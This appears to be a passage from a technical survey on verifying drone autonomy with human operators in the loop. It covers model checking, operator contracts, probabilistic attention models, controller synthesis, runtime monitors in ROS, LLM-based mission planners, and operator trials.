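The ICAROUS model has a similar gap, because it represents a simulation in which the components run one after another. In the version that uses NASA's flight software framework, the components run in parallel and exchange messages, so their steps can occur in many different orders. Humphrey and Muñoz report that some of these orders occasionally make tests fail. They had not yet modelled that version, although Spin is particularly suited to it.

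### From the model to the code

Humphrey and Muñoz put their corrections into an experimental version of ICAROUS and removed the code that had started the flight-plan handler separately. The new version passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the component that monitors other aircraft. The model had left that component out, so the proof was still correct for the model even though the corrections did not work everywhere in the software.

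Java PathFinder checks compiled code directly, so the code doesn't have to be translated into a separate modeling language first. In the wilderness search study, however, the code it checked was a model of the team, not the software that flew the aircraft.

To keep requirements and software together from the start, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) derives formal requirements from the conditions that must hold before, during and after each manoeuvre, including its guards, and links them to the controller's behaviour. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) instead looks for faulty state transitions in small drones by fuzzing, which means running software with large numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzing can expose faults that a model omits, but it can't prove that none remain.

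Engineers can also test the model against the system. In *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction*, Van Paassen, Bolton and Jimenez (2014) combined a model of the operator's task with a model of the automation for the ground control station of Paparazzi, a drone autopilot. They automatically replayed the model checker's traces in a simulation of the station. Despite its simplifications, the model matched the station's behaviour well, but it was still difficult to produce traces varied enough for a proper test. The study's abstract mentions no variable for who is in control.

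The stale-plan counterexample would be easy to replay in this way. A test program could start the planner on a simulated drone, switch to manual control, fly 90 metres, hand back control and check whether the autopilot accepts the old route. It should also replay the other four orders of events. A checker that stops at its first counterexample returns only one of the five, and if a programmer fixes only that one, the planner may still be able to commit a route it began to compute during manual flight.

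## Verification that includes the operator

A model checker can prove that a drone's software rejects every stale plan, but a proof about the software alone cannot show that the drone will get home. If the planner displays a turn-back warning while the operator is flying by hand, the drone's return depends on whether the operator reads the warning, believes it and acts in time.

In the small model of the guard, the operator could take over or hand back control at any moment. This works well for checking a rule that forbids something, such as committing a stale plan, because the proof holds whether or not the operator is careful. A rule that requires something to happen needs a further assumption, since the operator might do nothing. For example, to prove that a proposed detour gets an answer within 15 seconds, an engineer has to assume that someone looks at it.

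### Contracts for people

A contract states what a component guarantees provided that its assumptions hold. Engineers usually write contracts for sensors and programs, but they can also write one for the operator. These contracts, with illustrative numbers, describe a drone that needs approval for a detour:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The planner proposes a route | The route appears within 1 second |
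| Operator | The route appears on the display | The operator accepts or rejects it within 10 seconds |
| Vehicle | The operator accepts the route | The route takes effect within 2 seconds |

Together, the contracts imply that an accepted route takes effect within 13 seconds of the proposal. A tool can check this from the contracts without searching the planner's code, which keeps the number of states small. The engineers then check each component against its contract. If the operator takes 20 seconds to answer, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to that flight.

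### An automated copilot and its pilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied this method to a pilot and an automated copilot in a crewed tilt-rotor aircraft for short trips over cities. They wrote the copilot in Soar, a rule-based programming framework that imitates aspects of human reasoning. The pilot has the final say, a principle they took from airline crews' teamwork training.

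The aircraft has three position sensors: a GPS receiver, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it gives is close enough to the position from at least one other sensor. Among tall buildings, the GPS position can drift away from the other two. The copilot then reports the GPS as unreliable, and the pilot agrees or disagrees.

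Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the contracts in AGREE, a tool that checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the properties required of the whole system. Under the copilot's contract, the sensor in use stays the same unless a reliable alternative is available and the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" one step after the copilot reports an unreliable sensor.

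AGREE proved nine properties of the team. One is that the active sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Only "agree" can trigger a switch, so this property follows from the copilot's contract alone and holds even if the pilot never answers.

Another property, which does depend on the pilot, allows an unreliable sensor to be active in only three cases: the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. If neither of the last two cases applies, the copilot has already reported the problem and a replacement was available, so the pilot must answer. If the pilot agrees, the copilot switches sensors, and if the pilot disagrees, the first case applies. This argument depends on the contract, which doesn't allow the pilot to stay silent.

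Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot place requirements on a human *per se*". They treat the pilot's contract as a description of expected behaviour, which they can test with a person in a simulator. The interface can also enforce parts of the contract. For example, a display could grey out the command to abort a landing whenever the aircraft isn't landing. This would stop the pilot from using the command at the wrong time, but no display can force a pilot to answer.

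### A new route that needs approval

In the group's second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot notices it and aborts the landing. The copilot then reminds the pilot of the GPS fault, presents the best route to another landing site, and explains why it recommends that route. The pilot can accept the route or reject it by asking for alternatives, and then chooses one of those.

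The copilot can therefore propose a route, but only the pilot can commit it. This guard is stricter than one that checks who is in control, because the aircraft needs the pilot's approval even when the automation is flying. However, none of the nine properties concerns the route. An engineer would want to add at least two: that the aircraft follows a new route only after the pilot has accepted it, and that the route is still valid at that moment. Like any queued plan, the route can become outdated while the pilot compares alternatives.

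### Checking the copilot against its contract

The AGREE proof assumes that the real copilot keeps to its contract. To check this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker that extends the NuSMV tool Rodrigues used. They ran 24 checks for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. Between them, the simulations and proofs uncovered nine errors:

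| Location of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's design | 5 | The throttle could exceed its maximum |
| Translation into nuXmv | 2 | Some real-number variables became integers |
| Copilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced brackets changed the choice of recommended sensor |
| Pilot's "requirements" | 1 | The pilot chose a landing option one step too late |

In two of the five design errors, the copilot was not yet processing the pilot's answers, even though the contracts gave the pilot the final say. It missed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" because another program was handling that response, and it missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing.

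The two sets of proofs also don't match exactly. The Soar copilot had no concept of a recommended sensor, and it didn't check that a replacement was reliable before proposing it, although its contract required this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore matched each requirement to its closest equivalent in nuXmv. The AGREE proofs assume that the copilot obeys its contract, but the nuXmv proofs show only that it meets similar requirements.

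Errors made some early proofs worthless. One wrongly declared variable caused properties to pass that should have failed, and another error was discovered because certain properties passed suspiciously fast. Engineers can catch such mistakes by including a few properties that they know to be false.

A model can also leave out too much. When the group omitted its description of how the aircraft behaves, nuXmv returned a counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In another counterexample, the sensors recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The first looks like a gap in the model, but the second could happen to any aircraft that flies out from between tall buildings.

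### When the pilot does not answer

In 2021, the group left the question of an unresponsive pilot for later. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) addressed it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* using AMASE, a tool that adds faults to AGREE models. When they added the fault of a pilot not responding to an alert, two system-level requirements failed.

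The first was that the pilot responds to alerts, which a silent pilot violates by definition. The second was the rule that permits three cases when the active sensor is unreliable. AMASE returned a two-step counterexample. In the first step, sensor 1 is active and unreliable, a reliable replacement is available, and the pilot is silent. In the second step, the aircraft is still using sensor 1, even though the pilot never disagreed with the copilot.

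Ganeriwala and colleagues suggest reconsidering the first requirement if designers can no longer assume that the pilot answers. Their new copilot can switch to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds. They don't present this as a response to the counterexample, and it would solve only part of the problem. The copilot sorts errors into four ranges and apparently switches by itself only in the most serious one, but the errors in the counterexample are in the two middle ranges. The second requirement would still fail during the five-second wait, unless the designers added waiting as a fourth permitted case.

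The copilot changes the sensor automatically if the pilot doesn't answer in time, so a pilot who disagrees but takes six seconds to answer will be too late to prevent the change. The designers therefore need a rule for late answers, for example that a late "disagree" reverses the switch. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the project used AMASE to analyse a delayed response, but her summary doesn't give the result.

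In simulated flights without pilot input, the copilot switched sensors when necessary. It also learned from scripted pilot reactions when to issue alerts for errors in the two middle ranges. Because the reactions were scripted, the experiments can't show how often real pilots stay silent or how long they take to answer.

For a replanning vehicle, the safest approach is to have as few proofs as possible rely on assumptions about people. The control, freshness and suspension requirements can hold whatever the operator does, as long as the vehicle registers every handover. The engineer then needs a contract for the operator only where the vehicle must wait for an answer, such as when it proposes a detour.

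### Attention as a probability

If a model allows the pilot to be silent at any time, it does not distinguish a pilot who misses one alert in a thousand from one who misses half of them. A probabilistic model can include this difference. In a Markov chain, a system moves between states with fixed probabilities. For example, an operator might go from attentive to distracted with a probability of 0.1 per minute. A Markov decision process adds choices, such as whether the automation asks for help, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the choice.

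*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) combines models of the machine under automated control, the same machine under human control, and the operator's attention. The operator can take over only in certain states of attention, but the automation can request attention in advance.

Their example is a robot arm that puts objects in a box. The automation succeeds with 85 per cent of small objects and 50 per cent of large ones, while the operator succeeds with 95 and 75 per cent respectively. If there is one object of each size and the arm gets one attempt at each, the automation alone places both with a probability of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

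Suppose the automation asks for the operator's attention while it handles the small object, and this works 85 per cent of the time. An attentive operator handles the large object; otherwise the automation does. The probability rises to 0.85 × (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.5), or about 0.61. The 85 per cent for attention is a guess at what Fu and Topcu intended, because they write one product as 0.75 × 0.85 but give the result as 0.7225, which is 0.85 × 0.85.

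Attention takes effort, so Fu and Topcu assign it a penalty. They look for Pareto efficient policies, meaning that no other policy could raise the success rate without more effort, or reduce the effort without a lower success rate. They assume the attention model is given and suggest that statistical learning could provide it. Banik and Hovakimyan's handover model uses a cruder version of the same idea, with a single override probability in place of the operator's changing attention.

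### What a probability of at least 0.99 depends on

A probabilistic model checker calculates the total probability of all the runs that satisfy a property. Suppose the property is that a drone lands before its battery runs out. The operator misses the low-battery warning 10 per cent of the time, and the backup, an automatic descent, fails 5 per cent of the time. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the property holds with a probability of 0.995, which meets a target of 0.99.

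The 10 per cent miss rate has to be estimated from data, such as a trial with operators. If operators missed 2 of 20 warnings, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 32 per cent. At 32 per cent, the property holds with a probability of only 0.984, which misses the target. If operators missed 20 of 200 warnings, the interval would be about 6 to 15 per cent, and the property would meet the target even at 15 per cent.

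The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, but a faulty battery sensor could both suppress the warning and prevent the descent. In the worst case, the descent fails only on flights where the operator also misses the warning. Both then fail on 5 per cent of flights, and the probability falls to 0.95.

The figure also needs a unit, such as per warning or per flight. A probability of 0.995 per warning falls to about 0.95 over ten warnings, even if the operator's responses are independent. An operator who grows tired during a long flight will miss more of the later warnings.

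The calculation may also be approximate. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to predict whether a group of delivery drones would complete its tasks. With five drones and five tasks, their model had about 12 billion states. To get results within a second, they sampled simulated runs instead of searching every state, and stayed within 2 per cent of the exact answer. That is accurate enough to help an operator decide whether to send another drone, but not to distinguish a probability of 0.98 from one of 0.99. Their models cover the drones' movement, batteries and failures, but not the operator's behaviour.

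### Computing a strategy

Engineers use model checking to look for faults in a controller they have already designed. In controller synthesis, a tool instead computes a strategy from a model and a property. The strategy specifies which action to take in each situation so that the property holds or is as likely as possible to hold.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how the operator affects the result. A drone has to photograph an easy target and a hard one, and the operator will be tired by the second photograph.

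| Operator | Clear image of easy target | Clear image of hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Tired | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the drone visits the easy target first, the probability of two clear images is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If it visits the hard target first, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so synthesis selects that order. The drone model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the operator model.

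Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, applied synthesis to a surveillance drone. They cite incidents as reasons to consider the operator, including the crash of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft. Its operator commanded it to taxi at 6 knots, but the mission software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.

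The drone watches a road network with six waypoints and some restricted zones. It does most of the piloting, while the operator steers the camera and decides how many loops to fly at each waypoint. A poor image may require another loop. At three of the waypoints, the operator can also choose the next road. In a second version, the operator can choose the angle of approach too.

The synthesised plan covers the remaining choices and must have a way to continue after anything the operator may select. The operator can therefore redirect the drone without a takeover, and the automation doesn't have to compute a new plan. This removes one source of stale plans, but only for choices included in the model, which doesn't cover an operator leaving the road network to avoid a crane.

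In the operator model described in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, accuracy depends on proficiency, workload and fatigue, and a counter tracks fatigue. Feng and colleagues call the model hypothetical and base it on general trends in research on human performance. In one study they cite, people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rate eventually levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of its initial value. That supports including fatigue in the model, but it doesn't give the right numbers for a particular operator and camera.

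Feng and colleagues model the operator's choices in two ways. In the Markov decision process, each choice has a probability. In the stochastic game, the operator is the opposing player and may make whatever choice is worst for the mission. Suppose an operator picks a road beside a restricted zone on one flight in ten. The first model gives that choice a probability of 0.1, while in the second the drone's strategy must allow for it on every flight. The game's guarantee doesn't depend on data about how often operators make each choice, but the drone may take long detours to guard against choices that nobody makes. A later version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), computes the strategies with PRISM and its extension for games, PRISM-games.

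In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) build their operator model with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's apparent goals from their actions. Their system blends the commands of the human and the automation into a single input that stays as close to the human's commands as the specification allows. They demonstrate it on a wheelchair and on drone mission planning.

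Blended control makes it harder to record who is in control, because the human and the automation steer at the same time and naming only one of them would be inaccurate. A planner that accepts new plans only under automated control would need a separate rule for blended control.

### An operator who checks the drone's position

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines synthesis with experiments on people. An attacker feeds a drone false GPS positions that drift slowly enough to avoid automatic detection. The operator can notice the attack by comparing the drone's camera image with the map. The synthesised protocol determines the drone's route and when to ask the operator for this comparison.

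Elfar and colleagues first tested whether people can do the task. In simulated missions, 36 participants made 641 attempts, using three methods:

| Method | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Observing terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Examining landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate is about 17 per cent. An operator's answer is therefore useful evidence about the drone's position, but a planner that treated it as certain would be wrong about once in six checks.

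The protocol's probabilities are based on predicted similarity ratings, not directly on these error rates. Elfar and colleagues had people rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places on a scale from 1 to 5, then trained a program to predict the ratings. In the model, the operator will probably notice that the drone is not at its GPS position if the two locations look very different. This is plausible, but the ratings don't measure how often operators notice. Elfar and colleagues list a better measure of correctness among possible improvements.

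In the game, the drone must not use information it wouldn't have in flight, such as the attacker's actual moves. Elfar and colleagues ensure this by changing the order of play. The drone first makes several moves based on its believed position, and the attacker makes the corresponding moves after that. When the drone flies north, for instance, the attacker can divert it north-east or north-west but no further. If the operator's check succeeds, the drone corrects its position and the next round begins.

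On a ten-by-ten map, the operator's predicted success fell the longer the drone waited before requesting a check. Six moves was a good compromise in the first round because the predicted success was close to that for seven or eight moves and the detour was smaller. The drone needed more than four checks in total to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target under the worst attack, and this guarantee held only if the attacker waited until at least the end of the first round.

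Longer waits also made the calculation much harder:

| Moves before the check | States | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 948 | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 28,345 | 67 seconds |
| 7 | 490,021 | 26 minutes |
| 8 | 2,165,888 | 92 minutes |

A drone could not repeat the longest of these calculations after an unexpected handover. It would need to have the strategies ready before take-off, or use a coarser model.

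The model leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, although the protocol can limit the number of checks requested. In the model, repeating a check also doesn't change the chance of success. If errors were independent, two checks in a row would both fail only about 3 per cent of the time at a 17 per cent error rate. But an operator who has mistaken one road junction for another may well make the same mistake a minute later.

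Finally, Elfar and colleagues tested whether the safer routes pass over places that people are less likely to confuse. Participants saw images of the target and two other places, one that an attacked drone could reach on the shortest route and one that it could reach on the safest route, and chose the one they were less likely to mistake for the target. One group favoured the places on the safest route, as the model predicted. The other group showed no clear preference and said they hadn't had enough time to look at both images. Time pressure, which the model has no variable for, can therefore remove the advantage that the protocol relies on.

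### Which models of people have been tested

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) compares models of human operators, mainly from aviation. Only one of the twelve entries in its summary of models for formal verification handles probabilities. Simulation models handle uncertainty more often, but simulation can't cover every possible case.

The survey mentions few tests of these models against human behaviour. In the clearest example, the developer of an early model of trust in automation tested it in two experiments with an automatic process control. The experiments showed that temporary errors can reduce an operator's trust even if they have no lasting effect on the system, and that trust comes in degrees. Another model of trust reproduced several measured relationships between trust, self-confidence and reliance on automation. Neither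 result shows how often a drone operator will miss an alert.

Wang and Pinto report that methods for combining the workload of separate tasks are still experimental and lack extensive validation. They also cite evidence that people can perform worse when they have too little to do, so a model in which errors only increase with workload would be wrong for a quiet flight. On mode confusion, they consider it difficult to extract an accurate mental model from an operator. They include Feng and colleagues' drone operator model but don't mention any test of it against real operators.

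Probabilistic models are easier to build than detailed simulations of human thought, according to Wang and Pinto, but they transfer poorly to other tasks and settings. An error rate from people comparing maps with camera images is therefore a weak basis for predicting how the same people would respond to a proposed detour.

An engineer can still use an untested model to calculate how often operators can miss warnings without the system falling short of its target. In the battery example, the automatic descent fails 5 per cent of the time, so the 0.99 target allows operators to miss up to 20 per cent of warnings, provided that the two failures are independent. A trial then has to show only that operators of this drone, with this display, miss less than 20 per cent. Twenty misses in 200 warnings would be enough evidence, but two in 20 would not, because so small a sample can't rule out a true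 miss rate above 20 per cent.

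## Runtime monitoring and trials with operators

A proof about a model doesn't cover software that the model leaves out. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a property while the system runs, can cover some of that software because it reads the messages the components send. It checks only the order of events that occurs on a given flight, so it can't replace a model checker. But like a guard, it works with any planner, including one too complex to prove correct.

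### Turning a requirement into a monitor

The control requirement lets the vehicle commit a plan only while the automation is in control. A monitor for this requirement must know who is in control when it starts. After that it needs three kinds of event: completed takeovers, completed handbacks and attempts to commit a plan. It stores the current controller and looks it up at every attempt:

| Time | Event | Controller | Verdict |
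|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Monitor starts | Automation | |
| 12 s | Attempt to commit plan A | Automation | Allowed |
| 20 s | Takeover | Operator | |
| 23 s | Attempt to commit plan B | Operator | Violation |
| 26 s | Handback | Automation | |
| 27 s | Attempt to commit plan C | Automation | Allowed |

This monitor would allow plan C even if the takeover had made it stale. To check the freshness requirement too, the monitor needs an event for the start of each computation, with a plan number that links that event to the later commit.

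The monitor's verdicts are reliable only if the events it receives are accurate and complete. If the message that an operator has taken over is lost, the monitor allows the vehicle to switch to plan B while the operator is in control. A monitor that restarts during flight may have missed handovers, so it should reject every plan until it receives the current control status.

The progress requirement is harder to monitor because, without a deadline, a monitor can never detect during a flight that the planner has failed. With a limit of 8 seconds, it can start a timer when the vehicle needs a new plan and report a violation if the time runs out before the planner produces one. *RTAMT* (2020) presents a library that generates such monitors from formulas in signal temporal logic. The library has an extension for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used platform through which the programs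 on a robot exchange messages. A monitor can respond to a violation by sounding an alarm or starting a fallback such as hovering, but it can't make the planner produce a plan.

### Recording a violation or blocking it

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes a monitoring tool for ROS. When the tool detects a forbidden message, it can either publish a warning and let the message through (logging mode) or block the message (filtering mode).

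A warning about a commit during manual control comes too late, because the vehicle is already following a route that the operator didn't choose. A log is still useful alongside a guard that blocks these commits, because engineers will know the guard has a fault if such a commit ever appears in the log.

When a monitor blocks a commit involving a long-running task such as navigation, it has to answer the program that requested the task, as Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) show in *ROSMonitoring in Action*. In ROS 2, the current generation of the platform, a program requests such a task by sending a goal to a server. The server accepts or rejects the goal and, if it accepts, reports progress until the task ends or someone cancels it. If the monitor only deleted a forbidden request, the program would wait for an answer that never came, so the monitor sends a rejection in the server's place.

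To stop a goal that the server has already accepted, the monitor has to send a cancellation with the goal's identification number, so it must keep a record of every active goal. A rejection no longer helps at that point, and deleting the server's acceptance or progress reports would hide the task from the sender while the robot carried on with it.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor therefore checks a goal twice, when the request arrives and when the server responds. If an operator took over between the two checks, the monitor could still cancel the goal before reporting the failure to the planner. It also checks progress reports and tries to cancel the goal if one of them violates the property. An engineer could use this check for the suspension requirement, because the first progress report after a takeover would trigger the cancellation. The plan would keep running until that report arrived,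 so cancelling the goal as soon as the takeover completes would be better.

In their demonstration, a simulated mobile robot with an arm may drive only when the arm is in a safe position, and the monitor rejects new arm movements while the robot is driving. The monitor enforced these rules without changes to the navigation or arm software. The control requirement has the same form, with "the automation is in control" in place of "the arm is in a safe position". The demonstration involves no operator.

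The monitor also slows the system down because it sends each event to a separate program, called the oracle, and waits for a verdict before forwarding the message. All the events share one connection, so a check on the camera could delay a check on the route. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of goals, but they tested goals one after another and did not measure the delay when checks wait for each other.

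A filter like this is also weaker than a guard inside the flight controller, because it reads only a copy of the control status, and the flight controller's own failsafes never pass through ROS.

### Planners built on language models

Large language models are an obvious case for runtime checks, since nobody can prove in advance what plan they will produce. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a model that plans missions for PX4 drones in simulation. The model receives the user's request, a description of the surroundings and the drone's state, and returns a complete list of actions, such as taking off to 5 metres and then moving forward 3 metres. Ordinary software carries out the list and calls the model again only if an action fails.

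This planner receives control status indirectly, through the flight mode in the drone's state, which the software refreshes every time it requests a new plan. After a takeover, the model could infer from a manual flight mode that it should wait. But the flight mode is one line in a longer prompt, and the model might equally treat the interrupted action as a fault and plan around it.

A separate layer checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. It limits the altitude and stops any action that would cross a geofence, but it does not check who is in control. Adding that check would take one comparison per command, and like the geofence check, it would work regardless of what the model wrote. It would also cover cases where the operator takes over partway through a list of actions, when the model's copy of the flight mode is out of date.

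Some of the failures Uysal and colleagues report came from the interaction between arming the motors and PX4's offboard mode, in which an external program commands the drone. They suggest that each action should restore the conditions it needs by itself, but this could make takeovers less safe. If that included switching back to offboard mode, the next action on the list would undo a pilot's takeover, as each new waypoint did in ArduPilot's follow-me fault of 2014. Actions should therefore be able to restore the other conditions they need, but not take control back from the pilot.

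Uysal and colleagues wrote 108 test requests in eight categories, including eight unsafe requests. They describe typical behaviour and failures but give no success rates and do not describe an operator taking over. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) proposes that a language model acting as autopilot should report to the supervising pilot when conditions become complex, and request help or a transfer of control. The paper does not test this function, which covers only handovers that the automation starts.

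Another design avoids the conflict by not letting the model change the drone's behaviour itself. In *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025), a language model advises the operator from up to three points of view: safety, ethics and regulation. For example, when the wind reaches 22 miles per hour and is getting stronger, the safety adviser recommends flying lower and slower. The operator then decides whether to make a change.

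Advice can't violate the control requirement, but the operator has to read it and may have to resolve contradictions in it. In one scenario, the ethical adviser recommended turning the cameras off to protect privacy, while the regulatory adviser recommended keeping them on to maintain a record. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang developed the system on 15 scenarios and tested it on three others, without operators. They say they can't yet claim that it is useful to operators.

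### Checking the operator's requests

Software can also check the commands an operator sends to the drone. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson and colleagues (2026) treat an operator's gesture, spoken phrase or button press as a request that the drone may shorten or refuse.

Before making requests, an operator has to pair with one drone by sending it a message with the operator's position. The drone turns to face the operator and confirms the pairing. It continues to face that way, and it interprets directions from the operator's point of view, so it answers "go right" by moving to its own left. The drone is always in one of six modes:

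| Mode | What the drone is doing |
|---|---|
| NormalAutonomy | Flying its mission without direct interaction with the operator |
| ManeuverResponseArmed | Waiting for a request from the paired operator |
| ManeuverResponseActive | Carrying out an accepted request |
| Blocked | Refusing a request that would break a safety rule |
| EmergencyHold | Hovering or holding after interrupting a manoeuvre |
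| ReturnToAnchor | Returning to a recorded safe position |

When the drone receives a request, it first estimates the operator's intent and assigns a confidence level to that estimate. It then checks the manoeuvre against the terrain, the positions of other drones, its own flight limits and the quality of its data. If the full movement is unsafe, the drone shortens it step by step until it is safe, and rejects it if no safe length exists. It keeps checking these conditions while it moves and stops if one fails.

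One rule states that a request with low confidence must never start a manoeuvre. Nelson and colleagues express it in signal temporal logic, using "always" and "next", written ○. For a request m with confidence cₘ and a threshold C, a formula of this kind is:

□((requestₘ ∧ cₘ < C) → ○¬activeₘ)

The formula requires that whenever a request arrives with too little confidence, the drone is not carrying it out at the next step. Because "next" covers only one step, software that took two steps to process a request could start the manoeuvre without violating the formula. Replacing ○ ("next") with □ ("always") would prevent this. The formula must also refer to the specific request, or a mumbled phrase would require the drone to stop a manoeuvre it had already accepted.

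The limits on movement apply to each request separately. In the examples given, a sideways movement covers at most 1 metre, and the drone must stay within 5 metres of its anchor, the position it last recorded. But the anchor moves with each new command, so ten requests to go right can take the drone 10 metres without it ever reaching the 5-metre limit. The MCAS limit had the same gap, though this is less worrying here because the operator requests every step and the drone checks the terrain each time.

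The written list of transitions between states also lacks a way out of the blocked state and a way from the anchor back to the normal mission. The prototype recognises a spoken "disconnect", so its software presumably has such a transition. A model checker would find the omission if given a property like the one that exposed the stuck planner.

### What the prototype tested

Nelson and colleagues tested the three kinds of input in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone, a picture moving through a three-dimensional plot. When they placed obstacles in its way, the drone halted or shortened the requested movements. They conclude that the system can interpret voice and button commands reliably, but they don't give the number of participants or trials, or an error rate, in either the paper or the slides from its workshop presentation. The test therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but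 no reported measurement supports the claim that it is reliable.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list two threats to validity: they tested gestures only at close range in ideal conditions, and they used a general-purpose vision model that they intend to replace. The prototype leaves out turns, and the formal model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or communication delays. They built the software by hand from the requirements and have not carried out the formal proofs or controller synthesis that the formal model is meant to support.

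The model checks the operator's requests, whereas the control requirement restricts what the automation may do. Several parts of the model would still suit a guard on automated plans. Pairing gives the vehicle a definite operator, and when the vehicle turns towards that person, someone in the field can see the confirmation without looking at a screen. The planner could also use the mode, committing new mission routes only in NormalAutonomy.

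The limit on the age of data may be the most useful part. The drone rejects a manoeuvre if its information about nearby drones is too old. Similarly, a planner could propose a commit only if its copy of the control status is no more than, say, half a second old. The flight controller would still make the final check.

Shortening a movement is harder to transfer to a route home. A drone can usually stop safely halfway through a sideways step it has checked, but stopping halfway home can leave it over a lake. The return to the anchor also needs a guard, because the automation chooses this movement while an operator is still paired with the drone.

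### What operators miss

Neither a proof nor a monitor can show whether operators notice a change, how quickly they respond or whether they know who is in control. A 2024 NASA simulation measured the first two but did not test handovers. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In some runs one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in others poor visibility affected all four drones.

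Every pilot flew with and without a software assistant, in varying order. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base, which the pilot could accept or change.

| Problem | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
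| Poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the assistant, most pilots failed to notice the battery problem. The study's abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Eight pilots acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none acted on it only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be less than 1 per cent. The equivalent figure for visibility is about 6 per cent.

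Assisted pilots also responded faster when visibility dropped. All ten acted, after an average of 33.5 seconds. The five unassisted pilots who acted averaged 66.8 seconds, which excludes the five who never did. Reporting only the response times of people who responded makes a poor display look better than it is.

The pilots' ratings did not reveal the problem. They rated their awareness of the situation at 27.3 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, on a scale with a maximum of 46. Their ratings of workload and trust hardly differed either. People who miss an event don't know they missed it, so an engineer can't use operators' ratings of their own awareness to find out whether they notice a handover.

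The researchers scripted the assistant's warnings to match the problems, and its recommendations were always appropriate. Nine pilots followed the recommendations in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before one appeared. The study therefore can't show whether pilots would have rejected a bad recommendation. This matters for a planner that asks for approval, because asking is a safeguard only if operators sometimes reject its plans.

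Ten pilots are also too few to show that operators would stay within the limit in the earlier battery calculation, which allowed them to miss up to 20 per cent of warnings. Dulchinos and colleagues observed no misses in ten assisted battery runs, but the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate extends to about 31 per cent. Seventeen runs without a miss, each with a different pilot, would have brought the upper limit below 20 per cent.

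### Whether operators know which drones they control

*FleetScape* comes closer to measuring whether operators know a drone's control status. Six experienced pilots used a three-dimensional map in a headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They could fly one drone at a time by hand, draw a route for a drone or leave it to the automation. The map, the fleet list and the control panel all showed a drone's mode.

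The researchers paused each seven-minute run three times, hid the displays and asked questions. Pilots had to state how many drones were no longer flying automatically and why. The possible reasons were a lost GPS position, a near collision, a return to base or manual control. They also had to predict how many more drones would stop doing so within a minute. In the table, 1 is a perfect score for these answers.

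| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many had stopped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why they had stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| How many would stop soon | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

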